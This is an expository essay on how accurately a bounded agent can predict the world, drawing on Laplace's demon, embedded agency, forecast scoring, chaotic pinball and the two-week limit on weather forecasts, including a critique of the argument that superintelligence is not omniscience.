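# How accurately a bounded agent can model people and the physical world

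## What it means to model the world from inside it

To predict is to use past observations to work out what will happen next. A sailor does it with a tide table, a weather office with a supercomputer, and a friend with years of acquaintance. All of them have limited measurements, limited time to think, and a model of the world that is much simpler than the world itself. Physicists, statisticians and philosophers have each studied how much these limits restrict prediction, and which of them more data or faster thinking would reduce. These questions also apply to superintelligence, a hypothetical system far more capable than people at nearly all thinking but still bound by physical law. Such a system would calculate faster than people do, but it is not obvious how much more of the future it could predict.

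In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave the classic picture of prediction without limits. In *Essay on probabilities*, he imagined an intelligence that knows every force in nature and the position of every body at one instant, and can calculate what follows. For it "nothing would be uncertain", and it would know the future as well as the past. Laplace took his evidence from astronomy. Edmond Halley had recognised the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 as one body and predicted its return for late 1758 or early 1759. Alexis Clairaut then calculated the pull of Jupiter and Saturn on it and predicted that it would pass closest to the Sun in April 1759, which was right to within about a month. Laplace thought that a molecule of air follows laws just as strict as a comet's, and that its path looks different only because of human ignorance. But he wrote that the human mind would always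 stay "infinitely removed" from the intelligence he had described.

Later writers call this being Laplace's demon. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, split its powers into three: it observes the exact starting state, it has the true rule by which each state turns into the next, and it can apply that rule arbitrarily fast. If x₀ is the true state now and U is the rule that carries the world one step forward, the demon computes Uᵗ(x₀), which means U applied t times. It also has an advantage that Laplace does not list, which is that its calculation does not have to represent the demon itself, because he describes it as if it looked on from outside.

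### Why an agent cannot hold the whole world in its head

A bounded agent has finite memory, computing power, time and measurements, as every person, institution and machine does. Its model is whatever it uses to compute what will happen, from an equation to a trained network. Fidelity is how closely the model's behaviour matches the real thing on the questions the agent uses it to answer. A tide table, for example, has high fidelity on the hour of high water but none on the height of the next wave. The prediction horizon is how far ahead a forecast still beats a simple baseline, such as the historical average.

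A model has to leave things out to be useful. Bradley (2011), in *Scientific Uncertainty*, recalls Jorge Luis Borges's story of an empire whose mapmakers drew a map as large as the empire, which later generations abandoned as useless. Bradley grants that a full-size replica of the climate would be good for experiments, but argues that it would take too long to run to be useful for forecasting.

An agent that is part of the world cannot hold a full-size map of it. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, explain this with two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and acts on only through the controller, and he can hold the entire game in his mind. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to predict and change. She is smaller than that environment, so she cannot store an accurate model of it in full detail. Such a model would have to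 include Emmy, her model, and that model's picture of itself. Her self-model alone would need to be as big as she is, leaving no room for anything else.

A simple counting argument leads to the same conclusion. Suppose an agent's memory has n bits, so it can be in 2ⁿ states, and the world consists of that memory plus one more bit. The world then has 2ⁿ⁺¹ possible states, twice as many as the agent can represent, so at least two different worlds must look identical from inside. Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proved that no observer can distinguish all present states of a system that contains the observer, whether the physics is classical or quantum, deterministic or random. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, reached a related result about the future, that unerring prediction is "in a limited sense" impossible even in a classical universe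 without chaos.

Demski and Garrabrant point out a way around part of this argument, which is that a thing can be much larger than its description. An agent might know the world's true laws and starting conditions, if both are short enough, yet be able to work out their consequences only very roughly. They call uncertainty about what follows from one's own beliefs "logical uncertainty". So an agent inside the world cannot have an exact model with every detail spelled out, but it could still know the laws.

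Knowing a world's laws may help an agent predict it less than one would hope. In Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells, each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. The rule is short, but to predict one cell a single step ahead, an agent must know the 8 cells around it. Predicting two steps ahead requires knowing 24 surrounding cells, and a hundred steps requires 40,400, because each step adds another ring. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, use this grid as an example of an unbounded world that could contain a computing agent. They prove that the capacity of any such agent cannot exceed the size of its internal state, which is finite, and that some patterns of behaviour are therefore beyond it. Extra capacity lets the agent do more but never removes the bound. The theorem applies to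 a superintelligence as much as to a thermostat, but it is a weak result for practical purposes because it does not establish whether the patterns beyond the agent matter.

The standard theory of learning also has trouble with an agent that is smaller than the world. A Bayesian reasoner starts with a list of hypotheses, gives each a prior weight, and shifts weight towards those that predict well. The usual guarantees assume that the true world is on the list, a condition called realizability. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learning agent, considers every computable environment but is itself uncomputable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that even AIXI's list leaves out a world containing a second AIXI.

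An agent whose hypotheses are all wrong still has a guarantee about its predictions. If the penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the agent gave to what happened, its total penalty exceeds that of any model it holds by at most log(1/w), where w is the model's prior weight. With 1,024 equally weighted models, the excess is at most 10 bits, however many predictions the agent makes. The agent can therefore do about as well as the best model it holds. It cannot count on more than that, because Demski and Garrabrant warn that without realizability its estimates of averages and hidden quantities may be bad and its beliefs about what causes what may be wrong.

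### Four ways a forecast fails

A bounded agent starts from an estimate z₀ instead of the true state x₀ and applies its own rule V instead of the true rule U. At best it computes Vᵗ(z₀) rather than the demon's Uᵗ(x₀), and it may run out of time before it finishes.

State error is the gap between z₀ and x₀, an error in what the agent believes about the present. Bradley's example is a thermometer that shows 13.47°C when the air is at 13.45°C. Even a correct reading of 13.45°C leaves out the later digits of a true value such as 13.452934°C. Such small differences don't matter for most purposes, but in a chaotic system they grow exponentially.

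Model error, the gap between V and U, is an error in the rules. For example, a cook who doubles the roasting time for a joint that weighs twice as much has read the scales correctly but applied a bad rule. Cooking time depends on how far heat has to travel inwards, so a joint of the same shape needs only about 1.6 times as long.

A chess player is limited by too little computation. She sees the whole board and knows every rule, so she has neither state error nor model error, but she still cannot work out whether the position is won because there are too many continuations to follow. Forecasters also have a deadline, and Bradley remarks that a forecast of Thursday's weather is useless if it takes until Friday to produce.

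Irreducible uncertainty is what remains when the best possible model uses all the information available at the time. The evening before a football match, nobody can predict the referee's coin toss with better than even odds. This limit depends on when the prediction is made, because once the coin is in the air, a fast camera could supply information that nobody had the night before. In Laplace's deterministic world, all such uncertainty is state error that no instrument can yet remove. If the world is fundamentally random, some uncertainty remains even for Laplace's demon, which, as Frigg and colleagues note, would then give perfect probabilities instead of certainties.

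More computing power helps the chess player directly. It can also reduce model error if the agent has data to test more candidate rules, or if it used a crude rule only because a finer one took too long to run. It can reduce state error a little, because an agent can combine many poor readings into a better estimate. Climate scientists, for example, have few measurements from the open sea and the upper air, so they use a model to fill in the missing values. But calculation cannot recover a fact that left no trace in the data, and by definition it cannot reduce irreducible uncertainty. Where calculation cannot help, the agent needs new information, either from a better instrument or from waiting.

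### How to score a forecast

Accuracy means little without a baseline to compare it with. In a town where it rains on 30 days out of 100, someone who predicts "dry" every morning is right 70% of the time. A forecaster who is right 80% of the time improves on that by 10 percentage points out of a possible 30, or one third.

Correlation measures how closely forecasts and outcomes rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Suppose a forecaster predicts scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four people, who then score 2, 1, 4 and 3. The correlation is 0.6. It would still be 0.6 if she had predicted 11, 12, 13 and 14, even though every forecast would then be about ten too high.

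The share of variance explained, or R squared, does punish that mistake. It compares the forecaster's squared errors with those of a rival who gives everybody the average:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

The squared errors of the forecasts 1 to 4 add up to 4, and those of the rival, who predicts 2.5 each time, add up to 5, so R² is 1 − 4/5 = 0.2. An R² of zero means the forecasts are no better than predicting the average each time, and the forecasts that run ten too high have an R² of about −80. Many studies square the correlation instead, which here gives 0.36. The forecaster's R² would reach 0.36 only if she rescaled and shifted her predictions to fit the best straight line. Even then, her typical error would be √(1 − 0.36) = 0.8 times the rival's, so a correlation of 0.6 reduces the typical error about an individual by only a fifth.

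For events that either happen or do not, forecasters often use the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for "happened" and 0 for "did not". Lower is better. A forecaster who gives rain an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry, while one who always says 50% scores 0.25 either way. Demski and Garrabrant use the same formula in a card game, in which Bob states the probability p that Alice holds a high card and loses (1 − p)² dollars if she does and p² if she does not. Bob does best by stating what he really believes. A line of algebra shows why. If the true chance is q, his expected loss is

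q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term (p − q)² is the error added when the forecast probability p differs from the true chance q, and it is zero when they are equal. The term q(1 − q) doesn't depend on the forecast. If the true chance is 30%, a forecast of 30% has an average squared error of 0.21, and a forecast of 0% has one of 0.30.

### Good odds without a named outcome

Because of that remaining q(1 − q), a mediocre score can be the best anyone could achieve. A forecaster who gives each face of a fair die one chance in six cannot predict the next throw, but the probabilities need no correction. Laplace himself saw probability this way, as "relative, in part to this ignorance, in part to our knowledge".

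Testing such a forecast takes a long record, because a single throw cannot confirm or refute it. Forecasts are calibrated if events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. In the rainy town, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is calibrated and averages a Brier score of 0.21. Suppose a colleague gives fifty of the same hundred days a 10% chance of rain and the other fifty a 50% chance, and it rains on 5 of the first group and 25 of the second. She is also calibrated, but she averages a better score of 0.17. A farmer would prefer her forecasts, even though she never predicts rain with certainty.

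Probabilities can also look reasonable and be badly wrong. Frigg and colleagues show this with two apprentices of the demon who forecast the fish population of a pond, measured as a share r of the pond's capacity. Both can calculate without limit, but neither can measure r exactly. The senior apprentice has the true rule. The freshman believes that next week's value is 4r(1 − r), which is never off by more than 0.005 in a single week. Each takes 1,024 starting values consistent with the measurement, runs them all forward, and counts how many land in each of 32 bands. After four weeks their probabilities are still similar. After eight weeks neither can predict the exact population, but the senior's probabilities remain as informative as her measurement allows, while the freshman gives high probabilities to outcomes that do not happen and a low probability to the one that does. Over 2,048 random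 starts, his eight-week probabilities agreed with hers in about a quarter of cases, and nearly half were as bad as in the first trial.

Even the freshman's four-week forecasts were worse than they looked. Frigg and colleagues simulated casinos in which the freshman used these forecasts to set the odds. Each casino started with £1,000,000 and faced nine gamblers who had no information the house lacked. Of the 2,048 casinos, most went bankrupt after a few rounds, and the last closed after 40. Ensemble forecasting, which runs a model forward from many starting states, is standard in weather and climate work. Bradley, Frigg and colleagues conclude in *Model Error and Ensemble Forecasting* that it handles some kinds of uncertainty but does not help when the form of the model is wrong.

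Researchers disagree about whether realistic models fail as the pond model does. Frigg and colleagues concede that they have plausibility arguments for it but no rigorous proof. A working forecaster can also check her odds against outcomes and adjust them when they turn out wrong, which the freshman never tries. Even in the pond example, the two sets of probabilities converge again. By weeks 16 and 32 both have spread out towards the population's long-run pattern, so the freshman, though badly wrong about week 8, is roughly right about how often the pond will be crowded or nearly empty in the distant future.

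## How many bounces of a pinball can be predicted

Pinball is chaotic, meaning that small errors grow exponentially, but unlike most chaotic systems it is simple enough to work through with school geometry. In 2023 Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, used it to ask how far ahead a mind with unlimited computing power could predict. In his simplified version, the table is flat and frictionless, and the ball moves at constant speed and bounces perfectly off three round disks at the corners of an equilateral triangle. The player launches the ball, cannot touch it afterwards, and wants it to bounce among the disks for as long as possible.

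### What one bounce does to an error

Suppose the ball's actual path is parallel to the one the player believes it is on, but slightly to the side. A round disk would send the two paths in different directions because they meet its surface at slightly different angles, whereas a flat wall would keep them parallel and the same distance apart.

Let R be the radius of the disk and b the distance by which the ball's line misses the disk's centre. The ball then strikes the surface at an angle θ from head-on, where b = R sin θ. It leaves at the same angle on the other side, so its direction changes by 2θ. If the line shifts sideways by a small amount db, θ changes by dθ = db/(R cos θ), and the outgoing direction changes by twice that. After the ball has crossed a gap of length L to the next disk, the real path and the imagined one are at least this far apart:

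2L dθ = 2L db / (R cos θ) ≥ (2L/R) db

The last step holds because cos θ is never more than 1. Heninger's disks have a radius of 2 cm and are 5 cm apart, so 2L/R is 5, and each bounce multiplies the error by at least 5.

An error the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ m, is five atoms wide after one bounce and 25 after two. After twelve bounces it has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, to 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball predicted to hit the middle of the next disk misses it. At a speed of one metre per second, the twelve crossings take 0.6 seconds.

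The factor of five is a lower bound because it leaves out the sideways error from before the bounce and the error in direction left over from earlier bounces. ChaosBook's *Billiards*, a chapter of a graduate textbook on chaos, presents an exact rule that tracks both. For a ball bouncing straight back and forth between two of Heninger's disks, the rule gives a factor of about 6.9, so an atom-sized error reaches 2 cm after 10 bounces instead of 12.

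ChaosBook's strict definition of chaos requires mixing as well as growing errors, which means that paths that have separated can come close and separate again. With only one or two disks, the textbook points out, neighbouring paths would separate and never meet again. With three, the ball can go on to either of the other two disks after each bounce, and separated paths can come close again. This gives 2ⁿ possible routes of n bounces, or 4,096 routes of twelve.

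### The price of one more bounce

The same reasoning gives a formula for any chaotic system. If an initial error δ₀ grows at a steady average rate λ, its size after a time t is about δ₀ × e^(λt). The rate λ is called the Lyapunov exponent. Counted per bounce, it is ln 5, or about 1.61, on Heninger's table. The forecast becomes useless when the error reaches the largest size the forecaster can tolerate, Δ. Setting δ₀ × e^(λT) equal to Δ and taking logarithms gives the prediction horizon T:

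T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ₀)

The prediction horizon is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the tolerated error to the initial error, divided by the Lyapunov exponent. With a tolerated error of 2 cm and an initial error the width of one atom, the ratio is 200 million, its logarithm is 19.1, and the horizon is 11.9 bounces.

The number of predictable bounces depends on the logarithm of the initial error, so reducing that error by a given factor adds the same number of bounces however small the error already was. Measuring a thousand times more precisely adds ln 1000 / ln 5, or about 4.3 bounces.

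| Error in the starting position | Horizon if errors grow 5 times per bounce | Horizon if they grow 6.9 times |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 mm | 1.9 bounces | 1.6 bounces |
| 0.1 mm | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| 0.0001 mm | 7.6 | 6.3 |
| 0.0000001 mm (one atom) | 11.9 | 9.9 |

A faster computer would not help, because the calculation is already easy. Each reflection takes one square root, according to ChaosBook, and a phone could work out twelve of them in far less than a millisecond. But the player does not know the ball's exact starting position. Even if the player measures it to within an atom's width, the positions within that width lead to different places by the twelfth bounce. A perfect simulation of all of them would give the right odds, but it would not show which path the real ball will take. Locating the ball to within one atom across 2 cm takes about 28 bits of information, and each bounce uses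 up at least 2.3 of them, so the measurement stops being useful after about twelve bounces.

A player with poor instruments can predict slightly further by averaging many readings of the ball before the launch. But the error of the average shrinks only with the square root of the number of independent readings, so predicting one extra bounce takes 25 times as many readings, and two take 625 times as many. The player also needs a more accurate model of the table. If a disk is a hundredth of a millimetre from its position in the model, the player can predict only about five bounces, even knowing exactly where the ball started.

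A chaotic system can still be predictable for a long time if its errors grow slowly. The solar system is chaotic, but ChaosBook notes that astronomers have no trouble tracking the planets from year to year. Chaos is a problem for forecasters only when the prediction horizon is shorter than the time they care about.

### How small the first error can be

Heninger treats the width of an atom as a limit set by physics, citing Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which states that the more precisely an object's position is fixed, the less precisely its momentum can be. But the principle allows far more precision for a ball, because the same uncertainty in momentum means less uncertainty in velocity for a heavier object. Fixing a billiard ball's position more precisely makes its sideways drift before the next collision more uncertain. Albrecht and Phillips (2012), in *Origin of probabilities and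 their application to the multiverse*, calculated that the best compromise between the two uncertainties is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ m, about two million times smaller than an atom.

With that as the initial error, and errors growing fivefold per bounce, Heninger's limit would be about 21 bounces instead of 12. The billiard balls that Albrecht and Phillips consider travel a metre between collisions, so each collision multiplies the error by about 70, and quantum uncertainty dominates after only 8 collisions. On a real pinball table, the thermal motion of atoms in the disks would probably limit prediction well before quantum uncertainty did. Heninger is wrong about the source of the limit and may be off by nine bounces, but prediction still fails after a small number of bounces.

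Using quantum mechanics does not extend the forecast either. The ball is then a small packet of waves, and Heninger argues that the packet widens at the same rate as the classical error. Soon after the twelfth bounce, the packet covers the whole table, and the calculation gives only the probability of finding the ball in each place.

An air molecule, which Laplace compared to a comet, becomes unpredictable even sooner. Albrecht and Phillips estimate that the quantum uncertainty in a nitrogen molecule's path is about 18 times the molecule's radius by its next collision. They argue that all practical uses of probability for physical events, including coin tosses, have a quantum origin. They attribute the roughly one-millisecond variation in the timing of nerve signals to the random motion of molecules in water, and in their example a millisecond is enough to change the coin's flight by half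 a turn. They offer this as a plausibility argument that leaves out many factors, but if it is right, even Laplace's demon could predict tomorrow's coin toss no better than chance.

### The argument for a ceiling on intelligence

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023), Heninger and Aysja Johnson build a more general argument on the pinball result. They question the common assumption that a superintelligence would far outperform people at almost everything. They say a task can leave little room to improve on human skill either because it is so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, like noughts and crosses, or because it is so hard that no intelligence could do it well. They call the second case a low ceiling, and they think chaos produces it.

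They reason that no measurement is perfect, and that a chaotic system magnifies the error until the forecast is worthless. Greater precision extends the forecast only logarithmically. An agent cannot plan around what it cannot predict, so extra intelligence helps less in such systems. They give the weather as an example, and they suspect that chaos in the brain makes some important human behaviour unpredictable too. If so, they argue, a superintelligence would find it harder to gain precise, long-term control over a person.

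Heninger and Johnson concede that there are "undoubtedly many tasks" with ample room to exceed human ability. They also accept that the statistics of a chaotic motion can often be predicted when the motion itself cannot, and that a superintelligence might predict them better than people do. Where the statistics are predictable, an agent can use coarse-graining, which means replacing fine detail with averages that can be predicted on their own.

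Pinball shows how precise such statistics can be. ChaosBook considers disks of radius 1 with centres 6 apart, and a ball moving at speed 1. Nobody can predict far in advance when a particular ball will escape from between the disks. But if a player launches many balls at random, the number still in play eventually falls in proportion to e^(−γt), and the textbook gives the escape rate γ to 31 digits, beginning 0.41033840. At that rate, about four-fifths of the remaining balls escape in the time a ball takes to cross the narrowest gap between disks.

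The method behind this number uses paths that repeat exactly, such as a ball going back and forth between two disks or round all three in a triangle. Every path that stays on the table for a long time must follow repeating paths for a while. The faster errors grow around a repeating path, the fewer balls stay near it, so the growth rates determine how quickly balls escape. Three of the shortest repeating paths are enough to give the escape rate to three or four digits.

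This approach does not work for every chaotic system. Heninger and Johnson point out that in some systems the statistics themselves change unpredictably, and that others can settle into several different patterns depending on how they start. They add that some regularities may remain even in these systems, and that a superintelligence might find ones that people have missed.

### Playing well without predicting

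The weak step in the argument is from limits on prediction to limits on skill. Good pinball players consistently outscore bad ones, though no player can predict the ball's path twelve bounces ahead. Heninger explains that good players catch the ball on a flipper, aim it at a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flippers, and keep it away from the parts of the table where it moves chaotically. He regards this as support for his view, since the players score where the ball is predictable. But the twelve-bounce limit then implies almost nothing about the highest possible score, because the same players would use the same ramp if the limit were 3 bounces or 300.

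A player can avoid the chaos only if the table offers a more predictable path, such as a ramp. A ramp's walls guide balls that enter a little differently to the same exit, so errors shrink instead of growing. Heninger's limit does hold on his bare table, which has no ramp, for a player who can only launch the ball. Heninger says some real ramps release extra balls after a player has used them a few times, and he guesses that designers do this to bring the chaos back.

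An agent that can keep adjusting its decisions may also need less foresight. Millner and Heyen (2018), in *Prediction*, study this in an economic model. In each period a decision-maker chooses a number, such as a level of production, and loses money in proportion to the square of the gap between her choice and the best one for current conditions. Changing her choice also costs money in proportion to the square of the change, so one change of ten units costs ten times as much as ten changes of one unit. She therefore has a reason to want early warning. She receives forecasts for every future period, and new ones as each period approaches.

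If a decision can be changed at no cost, short-range forecasts can completely replace long-range ones. Millner and Heyen find that even with high adjustment costs and great uncertainty about the distant future, short-range accuracy can matter much more than long-range accuracy. Short-range accuracy matters less when a decision cannot be revised. The American Economic Association's summary of the research gives the example of farmers, who cannot switch crops halfway through the season. Critics of Heninger's argument have cited this work to show that control reduces the need for prediction, but it supports them only in part, because the decision-maker in the model adapts to a changing world without influencing it.

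### What control needs

The mathematician John von Neumann hoped to control the weather as well as predict it. Today in Science History's *Unstable Quotes* gives the physicist Freeman Dyson's summary, from memory, of von Neumann's talk at Princeton around 1950 about using computers on the weather: "All stable processes we shall predict. All unstable processes we shall control." The idea of controlling unstable processes is sound, because a system that magnifies small errors also magnifies small deliberate pushes.

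Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke turned this idea into a practical method in 1990. A chaotic system typically has many repeating paths, all unstable. The controller chooses one and waits until the system comes close to it. It then makes a small change to an adjustable setting to steer the system back towards the path, and does this again each time the system begins to stray. The controller needs to know only how the system behaves near the chosen path, which it can learn from past observations without the full equations. Limiting the controller to smaller changes makes the initial wait longer, and a burst of noise can knock the system away from the path.

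On Heninger's table, the obvious path to choose is the straight line between the centres of two disks. ChaosBook notes that a ball launched perfectly along this line would bounce forever, but any small error grows by a factor of about 6.9 with each bounce. To keep the ball near the line for 100 bounces through the launch alone, a player would need an initial error smaller than 10⁻⁸⁵ m, which is impossible in practice. A player with a camera accurate to 0.1 mm and a device that nudges the ball back into line after every bounce could keep it there much longer. The error would grow to about 0.7 mm before each nudge removed most of it, so the ball could go on bouncing for as long as the equipment worked.

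The horizon formula still applies to this player, but it now limits the time between corrections. With her camera the horizon is 2.8 bounces, so she must correct the ball at least that often. If she corrects it after every second bounce, the error reaches 4.7 mm, which she can still repair. After three bounces the error would be 3.2 cm, and the ball would already have missed the disk. No amount of calculation could predict the hundredth bounce from her first look, but she does not need to predict it that early, because she will see the ninety-ninth bounce first and each new look gives her information that the first one lacked.

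Control depends on correcting errors repeatedly, faster than they grow. The corrections must also act where the errors enter, while the errors are still small enough for the available force to correct. A pinball player has only one ball to watch, but new disturbances arise throughout the atmosphere, so steering a storm along a particular course would require constant measurement and correction over a huge area. Often an agent can settle for controlling something coarser, as a thermostat does when it keeps a room at 20°C without tracking individual air molecules.

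Sometimes an agent can change a system so that errors stop growing, and then it no longer needs to monitor the system. For example, a rod balanced upright on a pivot normally falls over, but it stays up if a motor vibrates the pivot up and down fast enough. This device, called Kapitza's pendulum, works without a sensor or a forecast. A pinball player could similarly prolong a game by putting walls around the ball's path, if the rules allowed it.

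The same conditions apply to Heninger and Johnson's point about manipulation. A manipulator who wrote a year of messages in advance would need to predict the victim's reactions for a year. One who talks to the victim every day sees each reaction before choosing what to say next, so chaos in the victim's brain is much less of an obstacle, but this manipulator loses control when the contact ends.

### Whether the argument would rule out people too

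People live among chaotic systems they cannot predict for long, yet they grow food, fly aircraft and build cities, so chaos does not prevent effective planning. Critics conclude that the argument needs another premise to show that a superintelligence could not greatly outdo people, namely that people have already found nearly all the predictable parts of the world and nearly all the ways of steering the rest. Heninger and Johnson offer no evidence for that premise, and continued progress in science and engineering counts against it.

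This objection is strong against the claim that chaos protects people from being outsmarted, but much weaker against what Heninger and Johnson set out to show, that some particular abilities have limits. Nobody who only launches the ball will predict the thirtieth bounce on Heninger's table, so any plan that depends on that bounce will fail.

Even a firm limit on prediction can leave a lot of room for improvement. A player who judges the ball's position to the nearest millimetre can predict about two bounces. An agent with atomic precision could predict about twelve, six times as many. In a contest between them, predicting just three bounces would give the agent an advantage, so it would not need to predict thirty.

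## How far ahead the weather can be forecast

The atmosphere has swirls of every size, from gusts around a house to winds that circle the planet, and forecast errors in the small ones spread to the large ones. Since the 1960s most meteorologists have thought that this limits forecasts of day-to-day weather to about two weeks, however good the instruments. In the 2020s neural networks trained on past weather began to outperform the older physical models, and two researchers have used one to challenge the two-week limit.

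### Where the two weeks come from

In 1966 the meteorologist Jule Charney and his colleagues reported how fast errors grew in the first computer models of the global atmosphere. In the most realistic model, small errors doubled about every five days, a rate that makes an error about seven times larger in two weeks. The report put "the limit of deterministic predictability for the atmosphere" at about two weeks, according to *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit*, a review of this history. A deterministic forecast gives a single outcome instead of odds. The five-day figure is out of date, since in current models errors of the size forecasters now face double about once a day.

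Three years later, Edward Lorenz argued on theoretical grounds that a fluid can follow exact laws and still look random to any observer (Lorenz 1969, *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*). Two states of such a fluid that differ by a tiny observational error will, after a finite time, differ as much as two states picked at random. Reducing the initial error cannot postpone that time indefinitely.

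The theory depends on small swirls changing faster than large ones. An error in a small swirl soon ruins the forecast of that swirl, which then disturbs the swirls twice its size, and so on upwards. How much faster the small ones change depends on how the wind's energy divides among sizes. If the energy at wavenumber k (the number of waves that fit into a given distance) falls in proportion to k^(−5/3), halving the size of a swirl multiplies its turnover time by 2^(−2/3), or about 0.63. Suppose, for illustration, that the last step, up to a weather system 5,000 km across, takes five days. The whole climb from the smallest scales then takes

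5 + 3.1 + 2.0 + 1.2 + ... = 5 / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 13.5 days

The sum has infinitely many terms but a finite total. An error that starts in a cloud 5 km across, ten halvings below the largest scale, takes 13.4 days to reach that scale. An observer who also measured every smaller swirl perfectly would gain about three hours. Each improvement in measurement adds less than the one before, unlike on the pinball table, where measuring a thousand times more precisely always added 4.3 bounces.

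If the energy instead falls as k^(−3), small swirls change no faster than large ones. Each halving of the initial error's scale then adds the same amount of time to the forecast, so better measurements could extend it without limit. The real atmosphere follows this steeper pattern at large scales and the shallower one below about 400 km. An error that starts small would therefore grow through its last three or four doublings in size at the slower pace, which lengthens the limit but does not remove it. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* reports that the main objection to Lorenz's model is that he used equations for two-dimensional flow, which go with the steeper pattern, but emphasised results for the shallower one. Lorenz (1975) himself cautioned that the theory guaranteeing an eventual loss of predictability "says nothing about the rate of decay".

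Detailed simulations have since shown how the errors spread. Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, describe three stages. Tiny errors first grow in thunderstorms and other areas of rising moist air, and within 6 to 12 hours the simulated clouds no longer match. Waves in the air and the outflow from the cloud tops then carry the errors outwards. Finally, the errors grow with the large weather systems, until after about two weeks even planet-sized patterns differ. Selz and Craig call this whole process the butterfly effect, to distinguish it from the ordinary growth of errors that are already large.

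### What forecasters have gained so far

Meteorologists usually score a forecast by how well it predicts the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, about half its value at the ground. They correlate the predicted departures from the seasonal average with the actual ones, and count the forecast as useful while the correlation is at least 0.6. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) report in *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* that the useful range of the leading physical model, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), grew from about 7 days to about 10 in thirty years. Hurricane forecasts have improved at a similar pace. On average, the US National Hurricane Center predicted an Atlantic storm's position more accurately five days ahead in 2016 than two days ahead in 1990.

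Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to better observations, better models and more computing power, but do not say how much each contributed. The Southern Hemisphere offers some evidence that better observations matter. It had few weather stations and balloons, and its forecasts improved more than the Northern Hemisphere's as satellites filled the gaps.

Computing power is harder to separate from the rest, because finer models and better methods of combining observations both need more of it. Adding detail greatly increases the amount of computation. The German weather service's ICON model takes steps of 144 seconds when its grid points are 80 km apart, and steps of 4.5 seconds when they are 2.5 km apart. The finer version has 32 times as many points in each horizontal direction and takes 32 times as many steps, so it does about 33,000 times as much work. Selz and Craig had to leave the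 2.5 km version out of their 45-day tests because it required too much computation.

### What a nearly perfect start would add

Zhang and colleagues tested how much longer forecasts could become. They used ECMWF's model, with grid points about 9 km apart, to run two ensembles of ten 20-day forecasts from each of six dates, three in December 2015 and three in June 2016. The starting states in the first ensemble differed by as much as forecasters' real uncertainty about the present weather. Those in the second differed by a tenth as much, a level of uncertainty the researchers think future measurements are unlikely to achieve.

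The correlation with the actual weather fell to 0.6 after about 10 days in the first ensemble and after 13 to 15 days in the second. By day 15, even the nearly identical starts had led to completely different weather. One of these forecasts had slightly mild temperatures in northern Europe and extreme cold in most of the United States, but Europe actually had a cold surge and most of the United States was close to normal.

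A short equation fits the growth of these errors closely:

dε/dt = (αε + β)(1 − ε)

Here ε is the energy of the error as a share of its maximum. The rate α describes how fast existing large-scale errors grow, and β how fast storms and other small processes add new ones. The factor (1 − ε) stops the growth at the maximum. While the error is still well below that, the time it takes to grow from ε₀ to a tolerated size Δ is

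T = (1/α) × ln[(αΔ + β) / (αε₀ + β)]

If β is zero, this is the pinball formula, and T increases without limit as ε₀ shrinks. If β is above zero, T cannot exceed (1/α) × ln(1 + αΔ/β), even if ε₀ is zero. Zhang and colleagues put a starting error of one ten-billionth into their fitted equation and got almost the same curve as for the tenfold reduction. They conclude that improvements beyond the first factor of ten might add only hours or even minutes.

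The first reductions in starting error extend forecasts much more than later ones. Cutting today's error by about 20% would add roughly one day, and halving it would add two. These figures apply to large weather systems. Even with the nearly perfect start, forecasts lost all skill within 3 days for features smaller than 200 km, within 5 days for those under 400 km and within 10 days for those under 1,000 km.

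The experiment mostly compared a model with itself, so it assumes that errors grow in the model as they do in the real atmosphere. Errors grew similarly in a single pair of runs with a US model on a 3 km grid, the only pair Zhang and colleagues had the resources to run. Two other meteorologists, Žagar and Szunyogh, questioned the method. Sun and colleagues (2020) replied in *Reply to "Comments on 'What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?'"* that Žagar and Szunyogh's concern about model error does not apply to a study of what a perfect model could do. That is a fair defence of the experiment, but it does not settle whether the real atmosphere has the same limit.

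### Models that learn from past weather

A physical model calculates the motion of the air from the equations of fluid flow, with simplified formulas for clouds and other things too small for its grid. GraphCast, one of the best-known learned models, is a neural network with about 37 million adjustable numbers and none of these equations. Google DeepMind trained it on decades of ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather from observations and a physical model. GraphCast takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, and predicts the state six hours from now. To forecast further ahead, it repeats this step using its own output as input. Each step covers as much time as 150 steps of ICON on the 80 km grid, or 4,800 on the 2.5 km grid.

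For one calculation in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) ran a coarse version of GraphCast, with grid points about 110 km apart, through a total of about 19 years of simulated weather. The calculation, which also traced the effect of every step backwards, took about four hours on a single graphics processor. At that rate, ten days of weather take about 20 seconds. GraphCast would be slower at full resolution, but ECMWF's 9 km model has over 900 million grid points and needs a supercomputer.

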